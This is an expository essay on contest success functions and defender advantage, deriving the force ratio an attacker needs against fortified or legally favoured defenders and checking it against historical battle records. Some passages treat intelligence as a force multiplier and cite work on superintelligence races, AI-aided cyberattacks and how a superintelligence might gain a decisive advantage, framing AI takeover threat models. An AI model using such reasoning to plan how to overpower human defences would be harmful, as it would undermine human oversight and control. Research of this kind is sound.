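# Defender advantage in contest models, and how large an edge an attacker needs to overcome it

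## Contest success functions and the advantage an attacker needs

A contest success function is a formula for each side's chance of winning, given the effort both sides put in. Economists first used such formulas to study rent-seeking, in which firms or lobbies spend money to win a favour from a government, and the version Gordon Tullock published in 1980 is still the most common. Researchers have since applied them to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and cyberattacks. In all of these, each side commits resources it cannot get back, and the side that commits more usually has the better chance of winning but can still lose.

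How much more capable an attacker must be than an entrenched defender depends on the chance of success the attacker wants and on how the defender's position helps. The attacker might be an army whose soldiers each fight better than the garrison behind the walls, or a team of expert hackers facing a company with mediocre staff and well-patched systems. In either case, an edge that makes victory likely may be far too small to make it nearly certain. The simplest case to start with is one where the defender has no positional advantage and both sides' efforts count equally.

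A is the attacker's effective force and D is the defender's. A side's effective force is its resources multiplied by how well it uses them, so a hundred soldiers who each fight as well as two ordinary ones make an effective force of two hundred. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (1989), the economist Jack Hirshleifer mentions an "effectiveness coefficient" of this kind as a straightforward adjustment to each side's effort. P is the attacker's chance of success, and the defender's is 1 − P.

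### The ratio, difference and all-pay forms

Tullock's formula, the ratio form, is

P = A^r / (A^r + D^r)

The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly a lead in effective force raises the chance of winning. The term comes from Hirshleifer's *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (2000). At r = 1 the contest is a lottery contest, in which a side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effective force, so an attacker with A = 2 against D = 1 wins with probability 2/3. The same forces give 4/5 at r = 2 and 16/17 at r = 4. When r is below 1, luck offsets much of the lead, and at r = 0.5 the attacker with twice the force wins only 59% of the time. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls exponents above 1 "rich-rewarding" and exponents below 1 "poor-rewarding".

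As r grows without limit, the ratio form becomes the all-pay contest, in which the larger force always wins and both sides bear their costs. Even a force of 1.01 against 1 is certain to win. Hirshleifer points out that the larger force is also certain to win in the Lanchester equations, a 1916 model of attrition between armies, once one adjusts the forces for fighting effectiveness.

Hirshleifer's own proposal was the difference form, a logistic curve in which the gap between the forces sets the odds:

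P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(D − A)))

Here k does the work that r does in the ratio form. With k = 1, two against one gives a chance of 0.73. The forms part company when the forces change in size:

| Form | 2 against 1 | 4 against 2 | 11 against 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, r = 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Ratio, r = 1 (lottery) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Ratio, r = 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Ratio, r = 4 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
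| Difference, k = 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| All-pay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Doubling both forces doesn't change either side's chance of winning in the ratio form. In the difference form, it helps the stronger side because it doubles that side's lead. Eleven units against ten gives nearly even odds in the ratio form, but in the difference form the odds are the same as for two against one, because the lead is one unit in both cases.

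Hirshleifer objected to the ratio form as a description of fighting for two reasons. It implies that a side that commits nothing loses everything, however small the opponent's effort, whereas real countries that surrender without resistance often keep something. He also thought that an extra battalion should be worth most when the armies are equal, because it can then change which side is stronger and so change the result. The difference form has this property. In the ratio form with r = 2, the return to extra force starts to fall when the attacker has only 58% of the defender's force and a 25% chance of winning; with r = 4, it starts to fall at 88% and a 37.5% chance. As evidence, Hirshleifer cites the military historian Trevor Dupuy, whose curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War show the return starting to fall close to equal forces. Dupuy attributed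 the slight deviation from equality to the better fighting quality of German units. One would expect such a deviation if effective force matters and headcount measures it imperfectly.

Hirshleifer still expected the ratio form to suit conflicts on a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to suit conflicts with refuges, poor information and winners who tire.

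### Where the formulas come from

Both forms follow from simple conditions, so using either form means accepting its conditions. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, gave the standard derivation, which Yu (2026) restates in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*. It assumes that more effort raises a contestant's own chance of winning, that two contestants who swap efforts also swap chances, and that the odds between any two contestants do not depend on what others do. Together these conditions imply that each contestant's chance is f(own effort) divided by the sum of f over everyone's efforts, for some increasing function f. One further condition determines the form. If multiplying all efforts by the same number leaves the chances unchanged, the result is the ratio form; if adding the same amount to all efforts leaves them unchanged, it is the difference form.

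Yu notes that the proofs need at least three contestants, and that the economist Pavlo Blavatskyy found counterexamples with two. So with one attacker and one defender, the conditions make the formulas reasonable but do not require them.

A more intuitive derivation starts from luck. In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) treat each side's performance as a noisy result of its force, and the better performance wins. A particular distribution of the noise yields the ratio form if chance multiplies force, and another yields the difference form if chance adds to or subtracts from force. Luck therefore scales with the armies under the ratio form but stays the same size under the difference form, which is why a side with a fixed proportional lead becomes nearly certain to win large conflicts under the difference form. Decisiveness, r, measures the lack of noise. Near r = 0 the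 result is a random draw that ignores force, and the other extreme is the all-pay contest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats luck similarly in its model of two states racing to build superintelligence. The odds depend on the capability gap and the level of technological uncertainty, and the outcome becomes deterministic as the uncertainty goes to zero.

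There is little evidence on which form is right. Jia and Skaperdas found few attempts to estimate contest success functions for war. The main set of battle records gives only the ratio of the two sides' combat power for the Second World War, so researchers can't fit the difference form to those battles. Jia and Skaperdas review a study by Sung-Ha Hwang, which found that the ratio form fits seventeenth-century European wars. In other fields, the candidate curves are so similar that statisticians struggle to tell them apart. Researchers usually choose the ratio form largely because it is easy to work with, and any value of r they use for a new kind of conflict is a guess.

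### The required ratio

The required ratio is the smallest A/D that gives the attacker a stated chance P of success. In the ratio form it takes two lines to find. Dividing the attacker's chance by the defender's cancels the common denominator:

P / (1 − P) = (A/D)^r

Taking the r-th root of both sides gives

A/D = (P / (1 − P))^(1/r)

| Chance of success P | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
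| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 3 | 1.73 |

For an even chance of winning, the attacker only has to match the defender's effective force, whatever the value of the decisiveness parameter r. Higher chances require more. In a lottery contest (r = 1), a 90% chance takes nine times the defender's effective force and a 99% chance takes 99 times, while at r = 4 a 99% chance takes only 3.2 times. An attacker who must win at the first attempt therefore needs a much larger advantage than one who can try again, and how much larger depends mostly on r.

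In the difference form, the attacker needs the same lead for a given chance of winning and value of k, so the required ratio depends on the size of the defender's force. The required lead is A − D = ln(P / (1 − P)) / k, or about 2.2 units for a 90% chance and k = 1. This is a ratio of 3.2 against a defender with one unit and 1.02 against a defender with a hundred.

Writers on military strategy use the term "offense-defense balance" for roughly how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and several of them measure it by the ratio of investment an attacker needs to win. Sean Lynn-Jones, for instance, described the balance as 3:1 when a state must invest $3 million to mount a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, object that this definition assumes the required ratio is the same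 at every scale, so that $6 million must be just enough against $2 million. They also object that it treats victory as certain above the threshold and impossible below it.

Their replacement is a general function F(A, D) that gives the attacker's expected success for any pair of investments. Two measures are based on it. The ratio-for-success is the defender's investment divided by the smallest attacking investment that reaches a chosen level of success. This is the inverse of the required ratio, so if an attacker needs three times the defender's force, the ratio-for-success is one third, and a higher value means an easier attack. The success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a given ratio between the two sides' investments. Both measures depend on how much the defender has invested, and a border wall shows why they should. An attacker can walk round a half-built wall, so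 doubling the spending to finish it more than doubles the trouble it causes.

The unbiased ratio form satisfies Lynn-Jones's assumption because its result doesn't depend on scale. Anyone who shares the objection is rejecting Skaperdas's scaling condition, at least for the conflict in question, and should quote the size of the defence along with any required ratio. The required ratio also depends on the units. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow investments to stand for resources spent, capabilities, or the utility a side gives up. Effective force is closest to capabilities, and a 3:1 ratio in capabilities can be a very different ratio in dollars.

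### Intelligence as a multiplier

The working assumption is that greater intelligence raises A, the multiplier in effective force, so a side that uses its resources twice as well counts as though it had twice as many. An attacker that wants a 90% chance of success at r = 2 then needs a threefold advantage in skill if the two sides have equal resources, and a 300-fold advantage if it starts with a hundredth of the defender's.

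This is an assumption that contest theory does not imply, but others have defined intelligence and capability in similar ways. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, an essay on how to measure intelligence, quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defined it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources in reaching goals. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) defines an AI's capability as the goal output it gets from each unit of resources, which is the same multiplier. Mohseni also states which further steps the model assumes rather than derives, including that a more capable AI depends less on humans and bargains from a stronger position.

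The weak point is the assumption that one number multiplies everything a side has. Jia and Skaperdas treat military capacity as the output of a production function, a rule that turns many inputs into one result, and the inputs to war include logistics and morale as well as technology. Intelligence may improve some of these a great deal and others hardly at all. Suppose it improves half of the inputs, such as planning and engineering, but not the other half, such as fuel or the loyalty of allies. If the two halves add up, an attacker with the same resources as the defender who needs nine times the defender's force must be 17 times better at the first half. If the halves depend on each other, so that force is the square root of their product, the attacker must be 81 times better at the first half.

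By contrast, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that strong superiority on only one or two dimensions "may suffice for a decisive advantage". It cites human groups that exploited fairly small leads in science, technology and planning. For this to hold in the contest formulas, either decisiveness must be high or those few dimensions must supply most of the force.

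### Fixed forces and chosen forces

The required ratio assumes that the size of each force is fixed. That fits a battle in which both armies are already in the field. It also fits the Colonel Blotto game described in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (Paarporn and Marden, 2026), in which two players divide fixed budgets among several contests. Over longer periods, each side decides how much to commit based on what the other is likely to do, so the sizes of the forces also need to be explained.

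In the lottery contest, suppose each unit of the attacker's spending produces m units of effective force, each unit of the defender's produces one, and the defender values winning v times as much as the attacker does. Each side spends until the expected gain from one more unit equals its cost. The defender then spends v times as much as the attacker, so the ratio of the attacker's effective force to the defender's is m/v. With equal stakes, an attacker with a skill advantage of 9 still has a 90% chance of winning. A defender fighting for survival might value winning three times as much as the attacker does, in which case the attacker needs an advantage of 27 for the same chance.

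With the difference form, one or both sides may spend nothing. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and one side values the prize at 400 while the other values it at 100. The side with the higher valuation spends about 66, and the other spends nothing but still has a 7% chance of winning. If both value the prize at 100, neither spends anything. The ratio form rules out both outcomes because the smallest effort wins the whole prize against an opponent who spends nothing.

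In recent models of cybersecurity, attackers respond to a stronger defence in different ways. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models AI-aided attack and defence with a Tullock function in which the attacker's investment both strengthens the attack and erodes the defender's tools. When this erosion is moderate, the attacker at first invests more as the defence grows, because there is more defence to erode, and later invests less. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), the defender moves first, and faster repair of compromised systems reduces the attacker's incentive to invest. If the attacker's cost of effort is high enough, attacking is not worthwhile even against the baseline defence, so an attacker who could reach the required ratio may still choose not to attack.

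Defenders may also fail to respond. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), on cyberattacks against organisations with trailing-edge defences, points out that theoretical results favouring well-funded defence hold only if companies pay for that defence.

### What can favour the defender

So far, the model has treated both sides alike. Real defenders often have advantages, and each kind changes the force ratio an attacker needs in a different way. A defender multiplier, b, makes each unit of the defender's force count for more than a unit of the attacker's, as cover and prepared positions do. The old military rule that an attacker needs three-to-one at the point of assault is a claim about the size of b. A head start, h, adds a fixed amount to the defender's force, so it matters more against a small attacker than a large one. It also breaks the scaling condition. In Yu's example, where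 every contestant has a head start, doubling all efforts raises the leader's chance from 1/2 to 5/9. The rules of victory can also favour the defender, if the attacker must win on all of several fronts or get through several layers of defence. Finally, the advantage may change with the size of the conflict. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and software attacks, growth on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

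## Defences that multiply the defender's effort

In the ratio form, the defender multiplier b scales up the defender's effective force:

P = A^r / (A^r + (bD)^r)

With b = 1 this is the plain ratio form, and with b = 3 a hundred defenders behind a parapet count as three hundred. The attacker's odds, P / (1 − P), are now (A / (bD))^r, so the required ratio is

A/D = b (P / (1 − P))^(1/r)

This is the required ratio for an even fight, multiplied by b. For b = 3 it comes to:

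| Chance of success P | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 27 | 9 | 5.2 |
| 0.99 | 297 | 30 | 9.5 |

When the defender's multiplier b is three, an attacker with three times the defender's force has only even odds. In a lottery contest, a 90% chance of winning takes a further ninefold increase in force, so chance protects the defender more than the fortifications do. As the decisiveness parameter r grows, the force ratio required for any given better-than-even chance of winning shrinks towards b. A rule that three-to-one is enough to win therefore assumes a very decisive contest as well as a multiplier of about three.

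### Weights inside and outside the power

Many papers print the defender's advantage in a different place. Michelle Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, give one side's output a weight φ and the other's a weight 1 − φ, after raising the forces to the power r. Mealem and Nitzan, in *Discrimination in Contests*, a survey of the ways contest organisers can favour a contestant, use a single weight in the same position. Written for an attacker and a defender, their version is

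P = A^r / (A^r + wD^r)

so w = b^r and b = w^(1/r). A printed bias of 3 means b = 3 only at r = 1. At r = 2 it means b = 1.7, at r = 4 it means 1.3, and at r = 0.5 it means 9.

With w = 3, the defender wins 75% of contests between equal forces, whatever the value of r. With b = 3, the attacker always needs three times the defender's force for even odds, but the defender's chance of winning between equal forces rises with r, from 75% at r = 1 to 90% at r = 2 and almost 99% at r = 4. Putting a bias of 3 from a paper that uses w into the formula for b at r = 4 would overstate the force ratio needed for even odds by a factor of more than two.

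For a physical position, b is the more natural choice. The "effectiveness coefficient" that Hirshleifer mentions adjusts effort itself, so it belongs inside the power, as b does. The derivation from luck also supports using b. If each side's performance is its force times a random factor, and the position triples the defender's performance, the resulting formula has b = 3 at every r.

### Dropping the condition that names do not matter

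Skaperdas's condition of anonymity requires that contestants who swap efforts also swap their chances of winning. It plainly fails for a garrison and its besiegers. Clark and Riis (1998), in *Contest success functions: an extension*, dropped the condition, kept the others and derived the weighted form.

Yu explains that without anonymity, each contestant can have a different function for turning effort into a claim on the prize. The scaling condition removes nearly all of this freedom. It requires that doubling every effort leave the chances unchanged, so doubling A must raise the attacker's function by the same factor as doubling D raises the defender's. Only power functions with a shared exponent r meet this requirement, and they can differ only by a constant factor. The conditions therefore allow a fixed weight that favours one side, but not a separate r for each side or a fixed bonus.

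Like Skaperdas's proof, this one needs at least three contestants. With one attacker and one defender, the scaling condition implies only that the chance of winning depends on the ratio A/D. A constant multiplier is then a convenient assumption about how position helps, and it would need supporting evidence. The conditions also do not require b to exceed 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas write that the defender has the advantage "typically, but not always", and b may well be below 1 when the attacker chooses the time and catches the garrison asleep.

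### When both sides choose their effort

Suppose each side now chooses how much effective force to buy, instead of having a fixed amount. A unit costs the attacker c_A and the defender c_D, and winning is worth V_A to the attacker and V_D to the defender. The attacker's expected gain is P·V_A − c_A·A and the defender's is (1 − P)·V_D − c_D·D.

In the biased form, a small increase in A raises P at a rate of rP(1 − P)/A, and a small increase in D lowers it at a rate of rP(1 − P)/D. Setting the gain from one more unit equal to its cost gives, for each side:

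c_A·A = rP(1 − P)·V_A

c_D·D = rP(1 − P)·V_D

Both sides therefore spend the same fraction of what winning is worth to them. Dividing the first line by the second gives A/D = V_A·c_D / (V_D·c_A), and putting this ratio into the odds gives

P / (1 − P) = (V_A·c_D / (b·V_D·c_A))^r

Reducing the attacker's cost of effective force offsets the defender's multiplier one for one. If the stakes are equal and b = 3, an attacker who produces effective force at a third of the defender's cost has even odds. Assuming that greater intelligence makes each unit of effective force cheaper, the attacker needs a 27-fold advantage in skill for a 90% chance of winning at r = 1, the same as with fixed forces and equal resources. If the defender also values winning three times as much as the attacker does, the attacker needs an 81-fold advantage.

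Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, solve the case with equal stakes and equal costs. Both sides always spend the same amount, and that amount falls as the contest becomes more lopsided. In a lottery contest, each side spends a quarter of the prize's value when b = 1 and three sixteenths when b = 3. The formulas can also be solved in reverse to measure the parameters. If the defender wins 75% of the time and each side spends 15% of what the prize is worth, then r is 0.15 / (0.75 × 0.25) = 0.8, and b is 3^(1/0.8), or about 3.9. In a real conflict, the hard part would be finding out what the prize is worth to each side.

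These solutions are pure-strategy equilibria, in which each side chooses one amount of effort and neither gains by changing it. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that such an equilibrium exists only if r times the favourite's chance of winning is at most 1. Above 1, the underdog would lose money on average, so it would rather spend nothing. The favourite would then need almost no force, but once it cut back, the underdog would want to fight again. The same condition covers unequal stakes and costs if one measures each side's effort as a fraction of its own stake.

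The condition always holds for r up to 1. In *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2016) find that the lottery contest (r = 1) has exactly one pure-strategy equilibrium for any set of multipliers and any number of contestants. With two contestants, the condition never holds for r above 2, because the favourite's chance is at least a half. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) extends this to larger contests in which every contestant's exponent exceeds 2, where each active contestant would need more than half of the total and only one can have it.

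The condition is tightest for attackers who want to be nearly sure of winning. A 90% chance of winning satisfies it only if r is at most 1.11, and at r = 1.11 the attacker's advantage in cost and stakes must be 7.2 times b. At higher values of r, one or both sides choose their effort at random. In the extreme case, the all-pay contest, an attacker whose advantage is x times b, with x at least 1, wins with probability 1 − 1/(2x). A 90% chance then requires an advantage of five times b, which is 15 when b = 3.

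With fixed forces, anything above 3 would have guaranteed victory in that contest. The difference arises because a favourite that can choose its effort sometimes attacks lightly to save money, and an underdog that occasionally defends in strength beats those attacks. So when both sides can adjust their effort, high decisiveness helps a capable attacker much less than the first table suggests.

### Having more to lose

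The ratio V_D/V_A enters the odds in the same way as b, but only by changing how much the defender spends. A garrison that has already committed all its soldiers gains nothing from valuing the outcome more highly, but its walls still help.

Stakes can also favour the defender when both sides put the same value on the territory at the start. Betto and Thomas (2023), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers*, model a war over territory worth V as an all-pay contest in which each side buys force at a constant unit cost. Each unit of the attacker's force also does an amount of damage δ to the territory, so the winner ends up with V − δA. An attacker who strikes harder is more likely to win but wins less, whereas the defender's own force does no damage to what it is defending. When both sides pay the same unit cost c, and x is δ/c, the attacker's chance of success is

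P = (x − ln(1 + x)) / x²

When the attacker and defender have equal costs, the attacker's probability of winning is close to one half if attacks do almost no damage. It falls to 0.38 when a unit of attack does half as much damage as it costs, to 0.31 when damage equals cost, and to 0.23 when damage is twice the cost. The defender is therefore more than twice as likely to win as the attacker if each unit of attack destroys at least as much as it costs. An all-pay contest without damage would need a defender multiplier of about 1.6 to give the attacker the same 0.31 probability.

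Much of this advantage comes from attacks that never happen. When damage equals cost, the attacker sends no force 31% of the time, which the model counts as a success for the defender. When the attacker does fight, it wins 44% of the time. If the model is right, records of battles would understate how much the defender gains, because they leave out wars that nobody started. *Political games of attack and defence* (2021) describes a similar pattern in a contest used in laboratory experiments. In equilibrium, attackers refrain about 37% of the time, while spending nothing is the defender's least likely choice.

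Betto and Thomas conclude that any extra cost of taking part would discourage aggression, because the attacker's expected gain in their model is already zero. This result depends on the attacker wanting the territory intact. An attacker who only wants to destroy it or deny it to the defender has no reason to refrain from attacking.

By contrast, *The attack-and-defense conflict with the gun-and-butter dilemma* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2025) models a conflict in which the attacker can have a slight advantage. Each side divides its resources between guns and butter, and the guns decide a lottery contest with no built-in bias. An attacker who wins takes the defender's butter, and one who loses still keeps its own. The defender has more to lose, since defeat leaves it with nothing to consume, but every gun it makes leaves it less butter to defend. If guns cost both sides the same and the attacker's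 resources are more than about 31% of the defender's, the attacker makes slightly more guns and wins 53% of the time.

Their solution also implies that when the attacker's guns cost less than about 83% of what the defender's cost, the defender outspends the attacker but still loses more often than it wins. Chowdhury and Topolyan stress that such heavy spending needs no psychological explanation. They contrast this with a 2018 experiment by Chowdhury and colleagues, in which defenders put in more effort than attackers, which the experimenters attributed to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

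Higher stakes make a defender harder to beat when attacking damages the prize, but they may not when the defender has to use part of the prize for its defence.

### Empty positions and very large forces

If the defender's effort D is zero, then bD is also zero and any attacker is certain to win, however large the multiplier b is. Hirshleifer raised this objection to the plain ratio form, and adding a multiplier does not answer it. The model describes a trench fairly well, since an empty trench stops no one for long, but not a vault door or an encrypted disk, which keeps out weak intruders even when unattended.

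The formula is also doubtful for large forces, because it assumes b stays the same at any scale. With b = 3, 30 attackers against 10 defenders have the same even odds as three million against one million. Real positions often have limited room. Suppose a narrow pass triples the strength of the first 500 defenders, and any others have to fight in the open. A garrison of 500 then has b = 3, but a garrison of 5,000 counts as 6,000, so b is only 1.2. An estimate of b from small engagements could badly mislead someone planning a large one.

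One way to relax both features is to allow draws. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe Blavatskyy's version, which adds 1 to the formula's denominator, leaving some chance that neither side wins. If a draw leaves the defender in possession, the 1 works as a fixed addition to the defender's side. An empty position can then survive a weak attack, and the addition matters less as the forces grow.

### Legal authority and knowledge of the terrain

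Some advantages of an established defender are not physical. Hirshleifer suggested in 2000 that one could adjust a contest success function for geography, organisation and even the way truth or morality can promote success. The tests that apply to a parapet also determine whether these factors act as multipliers.

The law sometimes sets a multiplier directly. Franke and colleagues mention California's highway auctions, which give small firms a 5% discount on their bids. Economists have usually treated the merits of a lawsuit as a weight on each side's spending. If the merits favour the defendant by three to one, then b = 3 at r = 1, and a plaintiff who spends 27 times as much as the defendant has a 90% chance of winning. A multiplier doesn't help a defender who makes no effort, which fits civil courts fairly well, since a defendant who never answers a claim usually loses by default, however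 good the defence would have been.

Its treatment of unlimited effort suits them less well. Osório and Luppi (2019), in *Argumentation Quantity and Quality*, object that even infinite spending on arguments may not guarantee a win in court. In their model only part of each side's argument is sound, and the opponent can turn the rest to its own use. If 70% of the plaintiff's arguments and 90% of the defendant's are sound, the plaintiff's chance is

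P = (0.7A + 0.1D) / (A + D)

which always lies between 10% and 70%. The plaintiff needs to spend twice as much as the defendant for even odds, just as with b = 2 in a lottery contest, but the required ratios soon diverge:

| Plaintiff's chance of success | Multiplier, b = 2 and r = 1 | Osório and Luppi's form |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 5 |
| 0.69 | 4.5 | 59 |
| 0.9 | 18 | No ratio is enough |

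Treating legal authority as a multiplier thus assumes that a sufficiently capable opponent can always overcome it. That seems reasonable where the law only makes each hour of the defender's work more productive, as when police with a warrant can search a house that others would have to break into. But where judges can't be persuaded beyond a certain point, whatever the lawyers do, the multiplier understates the advantage the opponent needs, and no advantage may be large enough to give a high chance of success. Osório and Luppi also represent the presumption of innocence as a constant in the denominator rather than a multiplier on the defendant's effort.

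Knowledge of the terrain is closer to a true multiplier, because it makes each patrol and ambush more effective but has no effect without troops to use it. The same knowledge can also serve a larger force, since a guide who knows the paths can lead a battalion as well as a platoon. Local knowledge can go into either D or b, but including it in both would count it twice, because effective force already includes how well each side uses its resources.

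The defender's knowledge of the ground is also an advantage that an attacker can reduce by scouting or hiring guides. An attacker that cuts b from 3 to 1.5 this way halves the ratio it needs for any given chance of success, without adding soldiers. If a more intelligent attacker also learns the ground faster, its intelligence both raises A and lowers b, so a required ratio calculated with a constant b will overstate the edge it needs. Learning the ground doesn't reduce the advantage of a stone wall in this way, because the wall remains just as high when the attacker knows exactly where it is.

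## How large the defender's advantage has been in war

Armies have long planned with an implicit value of b. Under the three-to-one rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. The US Army and Marine Corps base planning ratios on this rule. The Dupuy Institute's *Dupuy's Verities* (2018) quotes them as 3:1 in numbers against a prepared or fortified position and 2.5:1 against a hasty one. The institute, which studies historical combat records, is named after Trevor Dupuy, the military historian whose curves Hirshleifer used.

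The rule has at least two meanings. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The U.S. Army Three-to-One Rule* (2019), the Army's version gives the defender a 50% chance of winning at 3:1, which is exactly b = 3. In models used by the research organisation RAND, 3:1 is the ratio at which both sides lose the same fraction of their troops if the defender has prepared positions in mixed terrain. The Dupuy Institute could find no clear historical source for the Army's table of ratios and could not tell whether the table counts soldiers, firepower or overall combat power. Of these, only combat power comes close to effective force.

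### One sector or a whole theatre

In 1988 and 1989 the political scientist John Mearsheimer and the military analyst Joshua Epstein argued over the 3-1 rule in the journal *International Security*, as part of a debate about how NATO would fare against a Warsaw Pact invasion. According to the Dupuy Institute's *The Great 3-1 Rule Debate* (2016), Mearsheimer relied on the rule, and Epstein cited Dupuy's research against it. Mearsheimer then questioned Dupuy's data, Dupuy published a rebuttal, and the editors closed the exchange.

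Estimates of the Pact's advantage across Central Europe ran from about 1.5 to 2.2. NATO was safe if the Pact needed 3:1 overall, but much less so if the Pact needed it only where it chose to attack. Davis (1995), in *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, worked out how the two ratios are related. Davis divides a theatre into sectors and assumes that the fighting in each follows the Lanchester square law, under which a side loses troops at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. Suppose N_A attackers face N_D defenders, each defender kills at a rate K_D and each attacker at a rate K_A. The attacker's fractional loss rate, divided by the defender's, is then

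(K_D / K_A) / (N_A / N_D)²

Both sides lose the same fraction at 3:1 only if each defender kills nine times as fast as each attacker.

In Davis's central case, both sides keep a third of their troops in reserve. The defender spreads the rest evenly. The attacker masses on a fifth of the sectors and only pretends to attack on the others, where it has two thirds of the defender's strength. The two armies then lose the same fraction of their total strength when the attacker has 1.6 times as many troops overall, which gives it about 5.5:1 in the sectors where it masses. Under other assumptions about reserves and concentration, the overall ratio ranges from 1.2 to 2.1. It is highest when the defender partly guesses where the main attack will come and has 50% more troops there than an even spread would provide.

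These figures assume that the battle ends before the defender can bring troops from quiet sectors. If it lasts longer, the attacker loses much of the benefit of massing and needs a higher ratio. Commanders can usually move troops within a sector fast enough to respond, so Davis thinks 3:1 could hold for a battalion, a division and a corps but not for a theatre. In mobile warfare, where the defender has no particular advantage in any one sector, Davis puts the theatre ratio at 0.8 or 0.9. Here b is below 1 because the attacker still chooses where to concentrate.

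The square law also makes numbers count for more than skill. Biddle's *The State of Knowledge on the Determinants of Offensiveness and Defensiveness* (1989) gives an example in which each defender is three times as effective as each attacker. To match that advantage, the attacker needs only about 1.7 times the defender's numbers (the square root of three), and 200 attackers could wipe out 100 defenders while losing about 100 of their own. Extra soldiers both add fire and make each loss a smaller share of the force, whereas extra skill only adds fire. An attacker relying on killing power instead of numbers would therefore need the square of the required numerical ratio. For example, matching a ninefold advantage in numbers would take 81 times the killing power per soldier. It is doubtful whether real battles follow the law. Biddle lists about a dozen attempts to check it against historical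 battles and judges the results inconclusive.

### Dupuy's multipliers

Dupuy treated a defensive position in the same way as b, as a multiplier on strength. In a passage reprinted in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017), a force of strength y in a defensive posture p has power py. His Quantified Judgment Model, a formula for calculating the results of battles, used multipliers of 1.3 for a hasty defence, 1.5 for a prepared one, 1.6 for a fortified one, 1.2 for troops who are only delaying the enemy and 1.15 for troops who are withdrawing (Lawrence, 2022, *The Defensive Value of Urban Terrain According to the QJM*).

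Dupuy multiplies the first factor by a second one for terrain, which is 1.3 for rolling, mixed ground, 1.4 for a town and 1.5 for rugged, mixed ground. A hasty defence in rolling country thus has b of about 1.7, and a fortified one in rugged country has 2.4. On the same terrain, a fortified defence has a b only 23% higher than a hasty one. Across all the conditions he studied, Dupuy put the advantage of defence between about 1.3 and somewhat more than 3.0, so the three-to-one rule is near the top of his range.

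Dupuy drew these values from historical battles and calculated them for use together in his model, so using one factor alone is risky. Lawrence, who heads the institute, calls the urban figure a game construct that is no more valid than any other. He also says that researchers have validated the whole model three times, which gives some reason to think parts of it are near the truth, but that they have not validated it against a large set of urban battles.

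The model also leaves out luck. An attacker facing a multiplier of 2.1 advances whenever it has more than 2.1 times the defender's combat power, as in an all-pay contest. Lawrence compares this with Avalon Hill's board games, which double a defender's strength in a town and then settle the fight with dice, so an attacker with twice the defender's force still has a 50% chance of losing. The model and the board games have nearly the same b but very different values of r.

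### What the battle records imply

The Dupuy Institute tested the Army's rule on 672 engagements between forces of about division size, fought from 1904 to 1991. It then removed limited attacks, such as a battalion probing the enemy's line while the rest of its division waited, and tested the rule again. Apart from a few engagements at very low or very high ratios, attackers won as follows:

| Attacker's numbers relative to defender's | All engagements | Without limited attacks |
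|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.99 | 42% of 77 | 52% of 62 |
| 1.00 to 1.49 | 55% of 150 | 62% of 133 |
| 1.50 to 1.99 | 59% of 123 | 66% of 108 |
| 2.00 to 2.49 | 71% of 56 | 80% of 49 |
| 2.50 to 2.99 | 83% of 53 | 83% of 48 |
| 3.00 to 3.49 | 69% of 48 | 70% of 40 |
| 3.50 to 3.98 | 77% of 30 | 76% of 29 |
| 4.06 to 5.87 | 65% of 66 | 73% of 55 |
| 6.06 to 7.90 | 88% of 17 | 88% of 17 |
| 8.20 to 17.87 | 100% of 22 | 100% of 17 |

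Taken at face value, these records imply that defending gives no advantage. If 3:1 gave even odds, attackers near that ratio would have won about half the time, but they won between 69% and 83%. Fitting the ratio form with a multiplier to the full set, with each band placed at its midpoint, gives b of about 1.0 and r of about 0.9. Sampling error alone gives a range of 0.8 to 1.3 for b and 0.6 to 1.1 for r, and the true uncertainty is larger because many engagements come from the same campaigns. Without the limited attacks, b falls to about 0.7.

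One reason not to take these figures at face value is that they count soldiers, not effective force. The Dupuy Institute's *Post-World War II Cases from the Division-level Database* (2019) gives separate results for 51 engagements from the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 to 1973. Outnumbered attackers won 76% of 17 engagements, while attackers with between three and six times the defender's numbers won only 3 of 11. Extra soldiers can hardly have made an attack less likely to succeed, so one side's troops were probably much more effective and often attacked while outnumbered. In the Second World War, where the armies differed in other ways, attackers with 0.50 to 0.98 times the defender's numbers won 30% of 50 engagements, according to the Dupuy Institute.

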